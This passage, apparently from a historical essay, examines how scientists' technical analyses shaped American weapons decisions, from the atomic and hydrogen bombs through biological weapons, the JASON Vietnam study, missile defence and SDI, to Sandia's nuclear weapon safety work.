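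Yoshida and von Hippel (2016), in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, point out that Franck's committee of Chicago scientists wanted a demonstration to impress the allies and make arms control easier, while the panel considered one meant to make Japan surrender. The panel acknowledged that some colleagues feared for future negotiations, but sided with those who thought that military use would save American lives and improve international prospects. It also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, although whether a display would persuade Japan's leaders was such a problem.

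Stimson's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), which answered critics of the bombing, gave the fullest official reasons for not warning Japan or demonstrating the bomb first. He argued that a warning or display followed by a dud would have been worse than nothing, and that the coming test in New Mexico would not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would go off at the right height. The United States also had few bombs, and he thought only a tremendous shock would bring surrender. People at the lunch on 31 May had also worried that Japan might move prisoners of war to the site or shoot down the aircraft.

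These objections are strongest against a display in Japan announced in advance. An unannounced explosion over empty land would have avoided most of the embarrassment of a dud, but still used up a bomb. For the allied audience that Franck had in mind, the supply of bombs was less of a problem, because the United States was about to explode one in the New Mexico desert anyway.

Yoshida and von Hippel consider whether a demonstration of the atomic bomb could have persuaded Japan to surrender. The fireball from a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have been brightest after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of that by eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb over the forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think this second demonstration might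 have done as much to end the war as bombing two distant cities. Their view can't be tested, and historians still dispute how far the atomic bombs, rather than the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria, brought about the surrender.

The outcome depended more on who bore the burden of proof than on any of these estimates. Stimson wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard a responsible member of the government suggest that the United States should not use the bomb. The historian Robert Norris, whom Burr cites, describes Truman's decision as a decision not to override existing plans. Opponents therefore had to show that an alternative would work, and the panel's inability to think of one was enough to rule out alternatives.

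### The 1949 report against the hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American weapons programme, and Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, proposed responding with a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". The commission asked its scientific advisers, a group that Oppenheimer chaired and that included Fermi, whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. All eight advisers present opposed the effort in their report of 30 October.

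The General Advisory Committee (1949) described a design in which a fission bomb would ignite tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and the tritium would ignite deuterium, a cheaper and more plentiful form. Neither theory nor smaller experiments could show whether this would work. That would take a full test, and perhaps many. Even so, the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

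Once the ignition problem was solved, engineers could make the explosion larger simply by adding deuterium. The advisers expected 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs, but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The difference follows from geometry, because a blast spreads in three dimensions and a city covers two:

increase in area ≈ (increase in energy)^(2/3)

A bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area. The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. It recommended making more fissionable material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield.

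Six members signed a majority annex stating that the United States should never build the Super. They wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that renouncing it would set an example of limits on war. In a minority annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that existing instruments would probably detect a rival's test even without inspections. Both groups argued that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super.

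Unlike the Franck Report, this one reached the president in time. On 9 November the commission sent him a memorandum with its advisers' views attached. Lilienthal (1949), the chairman, explained in his covering papers, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, that three commissioners opposed development for the time being. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to develop the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build.

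### The case for building it

Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since the war, pressed for its rapid development, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They added that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it, and that military considerations decisively outweighed the moral objections. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they also complained that the scientists had no business advising on strategy.

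Strauss (1949) made a similar case in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American promise, or that moral arguments would sway "a government of atheists". He also corrected one of the opponents' most alarming points. The commission's memorandum had raised the possibility that about ten Supers would dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, but sixteen days later Strauss reported that new studies put the number at many hundreds.

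On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. His letter to David Lilienthal the same day was more cautious than the headlines. It ordered the commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible. A document quoted in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of American strategy, had raised the question of whether even a feasibility programme would prejudge later decisions. The advisers had effectively answered that question in October, when they said that nobody could find out whether the Super worked without building and firing one. According to The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March.

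### Could better evidence have prevailed?

More evidence of the harm would probably not have changed Truman's mind. Strauss agreed that the Super was horrible and destructive on an unprecedented scale, but the more destructive it was, the worse it would be for the Soviet Union alone to have it. By one common account, Truman asked his advisers only whether the Soviets could build it, and they said yes. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, he complained of being "blitzed" by the military but seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide.

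Evidence that the hydrogen bomb was hard to build would have been more useful to its opponents, since a bomb that couldn't be built would pose no threat. But getting that evidence required the tests they wanted to avoid, and they themselves put the chance that the bomb could be built at better than even. Their doubts also concerned a particular design, and lost their force in 1951 when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one.

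The most promising argument was that the United States could tolerate a Soviet hydrogen bomb. All five commissioners accepted that building hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs. Lilienthal thought the extra damage to the Soviet Union would be insignificant. If he was right, a Soviet lead would have hurt American prestige but would not have been disastrous for American defence. A detailed study of retaliation might have strengthened this case, but the Joint Chiefs would have disputed it, and Truman had every reason to trust them over physicists on that subject.

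The other uncertainty was how Moscow would respond to restraint. The majority had written that it was by no means certain the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade. In November 1955 Strauss (1955) told President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had carried out a test of one to five megatons. The test came only six years after the advisers' report, but it does not show what Soviet leaders would have done if the United States had held back. Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have produced some evidence on this, but it risked giving a dishonest rival a head start.

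### Would a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Teller had suggested that a fission bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea and burn up the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

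A fire spreads only if the burning material releases energy faster than it loses it. In very hot air, pairs of nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, which heats the air around them. But the heat also strips electrons from their atoms, and these electrons give off radiation that carries energy out of the hot region. The three physicists compared the two rates:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

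If the ratio of energy lost to energy gained is above 1, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out. Good measurements of nitrogen fusion did not exist, so the calculation assumed that the nuclei would react far more readily than seemed realistic. Even then, the ratio fell only to about 1.6, at a temperature of around 100 billion degrees. Reaching that temperature would require a bomb far larger than any then under consideration, and at that size a further cooling effect would set in. The paper still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

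Arthur Compton reportedly decided in advance what risk would be too high. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure came out slightly lower. If the account is true, his limit was an early version of the risk thresholds that AI developers now commit to.

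The three-in-a-million figure is doubtful. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no number and describes a stricter rule, that nobody should make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. The Los Alamos report gives a ratio of energies, which cannot be converted to a probability without also estimating how likely the assumptions are to be wrong. Bethe rejected the figure in 1976 and said that ignition was impossible. Compton may well have insisted on an answer before going ahead, but there is little reason to believe he set a numerical limit.

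The first nuclear test took place a year before the 1946 report, so only the earlier calculations could have influenced it. Those calculations supported going ahead, so the episode doesn't show whether the project would have stopped if they had shown that the test was too dangerous. Compton's rule would still have been easier to keep than a promise not to build the Super. Fear of a German bomb drove the wartime project, but the United States would have gained nothing by building the bomb first if a nuclear explosion could have burned the atmosphere.

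## Analyses showing that a weapon would not serve its owner

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb stressed how terrible it would be, which gave Truman a reason to want it before Moscow had it. Other scientists have argued that a weapon would be useless to the country that built it, or would hurt that country more than its enemies. Such arguments don't always work. The United States bombed North Vietnam even though the Sigma games had forecast that bombing would fail. Still, one might expect them to restrain leaders more often than warnings of danger do, because a leader who believes them loses nothing by holding back, even if rivals go ahead.

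### Biological weapons in 1969

By the late 1960s American biological weapons worked. In 1965 trials near Johnston Atoll, aircraft released the germs of tularemia and Q fever, two diseases that can disable an army, upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. In 1968 a jet sprayed a bacterial toxin near Eniwetok Atoll. The testers calculated that one such weapon could make 30% of people ill across 2,400 square kilometres, about one and a half times the area of Greater London. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years just when President Nixon decided to end it.

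Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against the programme for years. In 1963, as a government consultant, he toured its headquarters at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He later recalled an officer telling him that germs would be a much cheaper way to kill people than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason not to develop germ weapons. The United States could afford a nuclear arsenal and most of its possible enemies could not, so a cheap weapon of mass killing would help them more than it helped the Americans. American research would also show these enemies how to make one.

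This argument gets stronger as the weapons get better, so the Pacific trials supported it. Other critics made the more familiar argument that germs were poor battlefield weapons because they take days to make soldiers ill, sunlight and wind can spoil an attack, and a contagious disease may spread back to the side that released it. The trials weakened some of these objections, but an army under attack still could not wait several days for a weapon to work.

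Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a policy review, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one on 28 May 1969. Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), they met by chance at an airport, and Meselson had by then encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition on the subject. In September he circulated a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had signed but not ratified. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists the paper among the key documents of the decision. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee also studied the question and recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying its stocks.

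The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of biological weapons. Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon had insisted it needed chemical and biological agents to match the Soviet Union. On 25 November 1969 Nixon overruled the generals and renounced biological weapons, even for retaliation. In public he said that their effects were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, recalled a blunter explanation in private, that the United States would never use germs and would reply with nuclear weapons if anyone used them on Americans.

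### Protest, sheep and nuclear weapons

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after the army tested a nerve agent nearby. In February 1969 a television programme about chemical and biological weapons alarmed Congressman Richard McCarthy, whose questions put pressure on Laird. Critics were also attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The 1969 review might not have happened without these events and criticisms.

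The protests explain the timing of Nixon's decision better than its content. Most of the controversy was over nerve gas and other chemical weapons, so if Nixon had simply been responding to it, he should have given those up first. Instead he kept them for retaliation and gave up biological weapons. The scientists' arguments explain this difference better, because they applied mainly to biological weapons. Politics could also explain it, since the armed forces cared more about chemical weapons, which made giving up biological ones an easy way to please critics.

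Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, provide a somewhat clearer test of Meselson's influence. Nixon's first announcement did not mention them, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them as chemical weapons. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?*, and in February Nixon renounced them too. The paper probably had some effect, since it addressed this narrow question a month before the president settled it. But members of Congress had also complained about the omission, so Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, which introduces an interview with Meselson, overstates his role by crediting him alone with the decision.

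The 1969 decision probably depended on the United States having nuclear weapons. Safire's story and Meselson's argument about cheap weapons both make sense only for a country that can threaten nuclear retaliation. A government without a nuclear arsenal could accept every technical finding in the review and still conclude that it should start producing anthrax.

Even having nuclear weapons did not lead the Soviet Union to give up biological ones. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but provides for no inspections, and then greatly enlarged its secret programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and from the early 1970s an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat helped to develop weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet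 officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible, but in 1992 he led a team that traced the victims to a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really ended their biological weapons program. If he was right, the unilateral renunciation did little to reassure the Soviets, whom it was partly meant to influence. But Nixon's decision had not depended on Soviet restraint. The United States could still deter a Soviet biological attack with nuclear weapons, so the Soviet build-up did not refute the case for giving up its own biological weapons.

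### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In the spring of 1966, a senior military man remarked at a party that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam, to keep the other side guessing. Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, recalled that he and his fellow physicists could not tell whether the speaker was joking. In an interview for Web of Stories, Dyson identified the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Taylor may well have been joking, since Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, found that he had been more doubtful than other military leaders that the war would require nuclear weapons.

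Freeman Dyson belonged to JASON, a group of about forty scientists who spent part of each summer working on problems for the Pentagon. He decided to study the idea with three other members, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright. The Pentagon may have had its own reasons to agree to the study. Seymour Deitchman, who worked with JASON that summer, recalls in *An Insider's Account* military planners saying that "a few nukes" would close the mountain passes through which North Vietnam sent men and supplies. He thinks McNamara or his aide John McNaughton may have raised the question themselves.

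The four physicists assumed that the United States would attack only military targets in the war zone and would try to spare civilians. They left out ethics because, as Weinberg explains in *What is JASON?*, moral arguments would have made readers doubt the group's impartiality, and those readers would have thought themselves just as able to judge such matters. He also admits that he had expected roughly the conclusions it reached, and would not have helped write the report if he had expected different ones. That is a reason to check the report's reasoning rather than trust the group's neutrality, and much of the reasoning is simple enough to check.

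Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, found that the Americans lacked targets more than firepower. In one exercise, the crew of an observation aircraft flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company, an artillery battery and a missile site, and found none of them. The crew of a slower aircraft found 31%. Nuclear weapons would be good for destroying airfields and bridges, but North Vietnam had only ten working airfields left, and its soldiers mostly moved in small groups under trees.

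Earlier war games had made nuclear weapons look much more effective. In one RAND game, 208 of them killed 140,000 invading troops in 30 days, nearly 700 per weapon. In games at the Research Analysis Corporation, about 100 were killed per strike. The physicists traced most of the gap to the players' assumptions. RAND's players had marched 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days, while the other games let the invaders adapt to the threat. All the games were also too short, and the physicists expected that any of them, if continued for years, would end in stalemate with the enemy back in the forest.

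The group then considered how to block supply routes. Large bombs could knock down miles of forest across a trail, but only once, and the fallen trunks would shelter people from later blasts. The physicists guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate, 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day and reopen a substantial part of the network within a month or two.

Radioactive fallout was no better as a barrier. Suppose that explosions spread Y megatons of fission products evenly along a front L miles wide, and that a man walks across it two weeks later at three miles an hour. The physicists calculated his radiation dose in rem, and the dose to people living 200 miles downwind during those two weeks:

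dose to the walker ≈ 800 × Y ÷ L

dose downwind ≈ 600 × Y ÷ L

Someone walking across a barrier of one megaton for every 20 miles would get 40 rem, and could cross it twice without noticeable effects. People downwind would get 30 rem. If the United States renewed the barrier every two weeks for a year, and the wind blew towards them half the time, they would get about 400 rem, which can kill. A barrier strong enough to stop soldiers would therefore threaten the lives of civilians far from the front.

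The remaining option was to use nuclear weapons for the attacks American aircraft were already making with ordinary bombs. A RAND study had equated one nuclear weapon with about 12 ordinary sorties, and the air force had flown more than 28,000 attack sorties against the North in a year. Replacing those sorties would have taken 2,400 nuclear weapons a year, which the physicists raised to 3,000 because the year had included a long pause in the bombing. Even then, porters and bicycles would have kept some supplies moving.

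American forces, by contrast, were excellent targets because they were concentrated in 14 bases with about 70 target areas, each roughly two miles across. The physicists estimated that about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, delivered together, would essentially destroy American fighting power in Vietnam. Three well-placed explosions could kill about 5,000 troops, as many casualties as the war was then causing in a year. China had too few weapons for a full attack, but the Soviet Union had plenty, and guerrillas could fire small ones from mortars or tow them into harbours underwater.

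This part of the case depended on Soviet leaders giving nuclear weapons to guerrillas, which Tannenwald considers unlikely given how tightly they controlled the weapons. Dyson and colleagues had argued that an American first strike might compel Moscow to respond to protect its prestige, though they could not calculate the chance of this. Their finding about targets did not depend on a Soviet response, and it was enough by itself to make nuclear weapons look like a poor way to win the war.

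### What became of the study

Dyson remembers no official reaction to the report, which "disappeared from sight". Because it was secret, his friends in Europe saw only its title and his name, and some misjudged which side he was on. Weinberg never learned whether it had any effect.

Deitchman thinks the nuclear study worked. At a meeting around the start of September 1966, he heard McNamara say he had already read JASON's summer report, which Deitchman assumes included the study. When he returned to the Pentagon that autumn, he heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons. Nautilus Institute's *JASON's Tactical Lessons* makes a stronger claim, that policymakers shelved the option after the physicists' report.

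The evidence for either claim is weak. Writing nearly 40 years later, Deitchman could not remember anyone discussing the nuclear study at the meeting. McNamara did not remember the study, and told Tannenwald that he and McNaughton had not needed it because they were already totally opposed to nuclear weapons. McNamara had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first. In 1964, two years before the physicists began, George Ball had also made a long political case against using them.

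Officials continued to discuss using nuclear weapons after the study. In May 1967 the Joint Chiefs wrote to McNamara that a wider war might require nuclear weapons in southern China. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded American marines at Khe Sanh, General Wheeler looked into nuclear options for relieving them. Nixon's advisers considered nuclear weapons again during his first year in office, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. McNamara may have found the study useful for answering anyone who raised the idea, but there is little evidence that it changed a decision. The Arms Control Association doubts that there was a decision to change, because it believes the Johnson administration never seriously considered using the weapons.

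The nuclear study gave McNamara only reasons to avoid something he was already avoiding. He was much more interested in another of JASON's ideas that summer, a barrier of sensors and air strikes to catch people and supplies moving south. According to Deitchman, McNamara decided to build it even though the scientists had told him it had about a one in twenty chance of success. The bombing was not working, and he wanted something else to try.

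### Why decoys cost less than interceptors

A long-range missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere. There is no air there to slow a metal-coated balloon, so it travels as fast as a heavy warhead and can look the same to radar. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. Air resistance separates the balloons from the warhead when they fall back into the atmosphere, but by then the defender has about a minute left.

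An invented example shows what this does to costs. Suppose that a decoy costs $200,000, an extra warhead $10 million and an interceptor $5 million, and that the defender fires two interceptors at everything that might be a warhead. The useful comparison is:

cost ratio = cost of stopping one more object ÷ cost of adding it

For an extra warhead, the ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's is 1, because each side spends $10 million. For decoys the ratio is 50, because an attacker who spends $2 million on ten decoys forces the defender to spend $100 million on interceptors. If the defender's radar can rule out nine of the ten decoys, the defender spends $10 million and the ratio falls to 5.

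The interceptors will also miss sometimes. If each has an 80% chance of hitting, two fired at the same warhead will both miss 4% of the time, assuming their failures are independent. Out of 100 warheads, about four will get through. That might be tolerable when defending missile silos, but not when defending cities.

### From Sentinel to the 1972 treaty

In January 1967 McNamara took the Joint Chiefs and every past and present presidential science adviser to see President Johnson. The scientists told Johnson that a defence against a Soviet attack would not work and that he should not build one. Johnson did not build a heavy defence against the Soviet Union. But the Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress wanted some kind of system, and in September McNamara announced a light one called Sentinel, to protect the country against China. He put its cost at about $5 billion, and explained in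 the same speech that the Soviet Union could defeat even a $40 billion system by adding to its offensive forces.

The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe (1968), who had both worked on the problem for the government, argued in the Scientific American article *Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems* that China could defeat Sentinel as well. They described balloons, clouds of radar-reflecting metal strips, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion that would blind the radars below. An attacker could prepare these cheaply while the defender was still building. They also expected the system to speed up the arms race, because each side would have to assume that the other's defence might work.

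Sentinel soon ran into trouble, but mostly because its interceptors carried nuclear warheads and residents of Boston, Chicago and Seattle did not want them nearby. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would protect missile silos in thinly populated areas. Scientists testified against Safeguard in Congress, and it survived a Senate vote that August only because the vice president broke a tie.

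In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They later cut the limit to one site. The United States completed its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months.

The treaty followed the scientists' argument that a defence would only provoke more offensive missiles. The scientists had also taken that argument to decision-makers, and McNamara used it in 1967 when he tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Kosygin was unimpressed and thought it odd to object to a defensive weapon. By 1972 Soviet leaders had several reasons to agree to a limit, including the expense and the fear that American technology would outdo theirs. Nixon's officials, unlike the critics, concluded that Moscow had bargained only because the United States was building Safeguard. The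 scientists probably helped make a limit acceptable in Washington, where Safeguard had almost lost in the Senate, but it is harder to credit them with the Soviet decision to sign.

### Software that nobody could test

In March 1983 Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the navy, joined a panel on the computing such a defence would need, which paid him $1,000 a day. He resigned in June 1985.

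Parnas (1985) gave his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Programmers would have to write the software without knowing what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like. They could not test it under realistic conditions, since that would require a nuclear war, and a real attack would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave in between, because small changes in load have small effects. But a single wrong character in a program can make the whole system fail, so success in a hundred tests is weak evidence about an untested case. Parnas concluded that the United States could never trust the shield enough to give up its missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles in case the shield worked.

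Supporters pointed out that the telephone network also ran on enormous programs and was very reliable. Parnas replied that telephone engineers could correct their software in daily use and that a dropped call was not a catastrophe. The panel he had left gave a better answer in December 1985. It agreed that a tightly centralised system might be impossible to build, but thought a looser one, in which groups of weapons fought largely on their own, could work. Engineers could test each group separately, and the failure of one would not disable the rest. But a flaw common to every group could still disable them all at once. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, saw a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in war.

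The American Physical Society (1987) examined the beam weapons in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*. Its study group, which included laser specialists and had access to secret information, found that the chemical lasers then under development needed at least 100 times more power to destroy rising missiles, and that other components needed improvements of similar size or larger. The group estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take ten or more years of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work.

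The Pentagon called the review too pessimistic, and supporters noted that it ignored interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it. This objection was fair, since by 1987 the Pentagon was planning its first deployment around such interceptors. The finding also gave supporters an argument for more money, because only research could show whether the lasers could work. Engineers may solve a shortage of laser power, but no research could have removed the limit in the Vietnam case, where each tree could fall only once.

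The Reagan administration had meanwhile accepted a test that critics of its missile defence programme could use. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser on arms control, said that the United States should deploy a defence only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than adding the missiles to overcome it. Congress wrote similar conditions into law that year. This was an early threshold commitment, and no system ever met its conditions. It isn't clear that the commitment prevented deployment, because the beam weapons were far from ready, Congress kept cutting the budget, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In 1993 the Clinton administration ended the programme, which had cost about $30 billion.

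### Why leaders listened to physicists first

Computer experts had doubted missile defence long before Parnas. In 1969 some of them formed a group to oppose Safeguard, arguing that nobody could make such complicated software reliable, but they had little influence. Rebecca Slayton (2013), in *Arguments that Count*, attributes this to the kind of evidence each profession could offer. Physicists could start from accepted laws and calculate how a balloon moves in space or how much power a laser needs, and opponents could check the numbers. Computer experts mostly had stories of projects that had run late or failed, and a determined official could answer that the next project would have better managers.

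Software engineering was only just becoming a discipline in 1969. By 1985 it had textbooks, studies of errors and an established vocabulary for explaining why large programs fail, so Parnas could present the problem as a limit of the technology rather than as bad management. This timing fits Slayton's explanation, but physicists also had prestige from the atomic bomb and seats on the president's advisory committees, so it is difficult to tell how much of their influence came from their calculations.

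### The reply from supporters of missile defence

The critics usually judged missile defence by whether it could shield the whole population from a full Soviet attack, its most difficult task. Supporters answer that a less capable defence can still be useful. If it protects half of a country's missile silos, an enemy can't count on destroying them in a surprise attack. It might also stop a missile launched by accident, or a few missiles from a small state that has never tested its decoys against a modern radar.

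Supporters of missile defense also object to judging it by the cost of interceptors relative to the missiles they stop. A city is worth far more than two interceptors, so firing them makes sense even if the incoming missile was cheap. Israel regularly uses interceptors that cost tens of thousands of dollars to stop rockets that cost much less. This objection is sound when the attacker has a limited supply of missiles. But the cost ratio matters against a large, rich opponent, which can keep adding missiles until the defender runs out of interceptors.

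Events have partly supported each side. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 and began installing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004, mainly against North Korea. The interceptors have hit their targets in just over half of their tests, which the testers plan in advance. Israel's defences shot down many of the ballistic missiles Iran fired in April 2024, but there is no sign that those missiles carried the balloon decoys Garwin and Bethe described. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile defence that would again include interceptors in space.

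A missile defence may also benefit its owner before it works. Some of Reagan's supporters credit his programme with frightening Soviet leaders into arms-control agreements, although historians disagree about how much it mattered. An analysis of whether interceptors would hit their targets does not cover this benefit.

### Uselessness compared with danger

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the clearest success for the argument that a weapon is useless, and the 1972 treaty is a partial one. Scientists who argued that a weapon was dangerous did worse in 1945 and 1949. But these few cases are a poor basis for comparing the two arguments, because the weapons also differed. Experts can argue convincingly that a weapon is useless only when that is at least partly true, and leaders want such weapons less to begin with. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb argued that it would add little to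 the American arsenal, but the Joint Chiefs disagreed.

A fairer comparison would hold the weapon constant. The 26 war games that Pauly studied come closer to this because they all concerned nuclear weapons. Players objected far more often that the weapons would be useless or would bring retaliation than that using them would be wrong. Retaliation is a danger to the side that uses the weapon, so players seem to have cared more about the consequences for their own side than about the harm to other people.

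The Sigma games met that standard but did not persuade President Johnson, who had no other way to save South Vietnam. Nixon could give up biological weapons and still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

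## Tests on hardware: the campaign over unsafe nuclear bombs

In the early 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, concluded that a fire or a crash might set off some of the older weapons. The government already had a strong reason to prevent such an accident. The engineers asked the armed forces only to refit or retire the worst designs, which was much less than the opponents of the hydrogen bomb had asked for. They could also show people burned and crushed parts, which ought to be more persuasive than a calculation. Even so, the last of the weapons they worried about stayed on alert until 1990.

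Participants wrote most of the surviving accounts of the campaign. The fullest is Stevens (2001), *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (S2C stands for safety, security and control). Stevens managed Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968 to 1985, and he admits that others could interpret some of the events differently.

### Crashes and fires

Early nuclear bombs could not explode until someone inserted the fissile material. In the late 1950s the United States began to replace them with sealed bombs that already contained it. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that the sealed bombs needed less maintenance and were ready sooner. But a plane that crashed with a sealed bomb on board was carrying a complete weapon.

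On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One came down by parachute, and the other broke apart on impact. Neither exploded, but the physicist Sidney Drell later said that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating plane moves much like one dropped on purpose, so sensing the fall is not enough to distinguish an accident from an attack.

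Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the Goldsboro bombs safer, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the crash, according to Stevens, bombs of that type stayed in storage and were not deployed until crews had modified them. So the military could act quickly on safety when a crash had just happened and a remedy was ready.

More accidents followed. In 1964 a B-58 slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968 set off the conventional explosives in several bombs and scattered plutonium. Donnell counts 32 serious accidents in all, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. All but one had happened by 1968.

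### One in a million

In the 1960s a typical military requirement said that the chance of a component failure setting off a warhead must not exceed one in a million. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that the figure was ambiguous. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 of them, the national risk was:

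10,000 weapons × 1/1,000,000 per weapon = 1/100

No politician would have accepted a one in a hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The requirement also gave no time period. A risk of one in a hundred per year would come to about 26% over thirty years. Walske consulted Sandia's engineers and learned that they had meant one in a million per accident.

On 14 March 1968 Walske issued new criteria, which set two main limits on the chance of a nuclear explosion before launch:

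- in normal storage and operation, one in a billion per warhead over its lifetime;
- in an abnormal environment, such as a crash or a fire, one in a million per warhead for each accident or exposure.

For 10,000 weapons, the first limit reduces the lifetime risk to one in 100,000. But Walske wrote the criteria for future weapons, and he understood from the laboratories that meeting them would not add to development time or cost. Thousands of older weapons stayed in service without having to meet the criteria.

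Nobody could check the second limit by testing. If a number of weapons go through similar fires and none explodes, a rough statistical rule gives the highest risk that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible risk per fire ≈ 3 ÷ number of weapons burned

By the late 1960s, 23 American nuclear weapons had been in accidental fires, and none had produced a nuclear explosion. That record is consistent with a risk of up to about 13% per fire. To show that the risk was no more than one in a million, engineers would have had to burn about three million weapons without a nuclear explosion.

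Calculating the probabilities did not work either. Stevens had seen military contractors claim figures as low as one in a hundred billion, with no data that could support them. His staff tried to trace every way a circuit could fail, using the wiring of an imaginary electric stove to avoid secrecy rules, and found far too many to analyse. He therefore told his engineers to find a design whose safety did not depend on probabilities. He wanted them to be able to put the safety parts on a table, say how each would behave in an accident, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong.

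### What fire does to a circuit board

Weapon designers had assumed that a fire would make a bomb harmless, because the solder would melt and break the circuits or a short circuit would carry the current safely to ground. Donnell says these assumptions had no technical basis. From 1969, a group at Sandia led by Stan Spray tested the assumptions by burning, crushing and overloading weapon parts.

The plastic and fibreglass in a circuit board normally insulate its wires from one another. At high temperatures these materials char and begin to conduct electricity, so current can pass between wires that were meant to be separate. Melted solder can also flow back into place and reconnect a broken circuit. Once a board has overheated, an engineer can't tell from the circuit diagram where the current will go. By early 1972 Spray's group had found that every combination of board and protective plastic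 it tested would develop short circuits within a certain range of temperatures and heating times.

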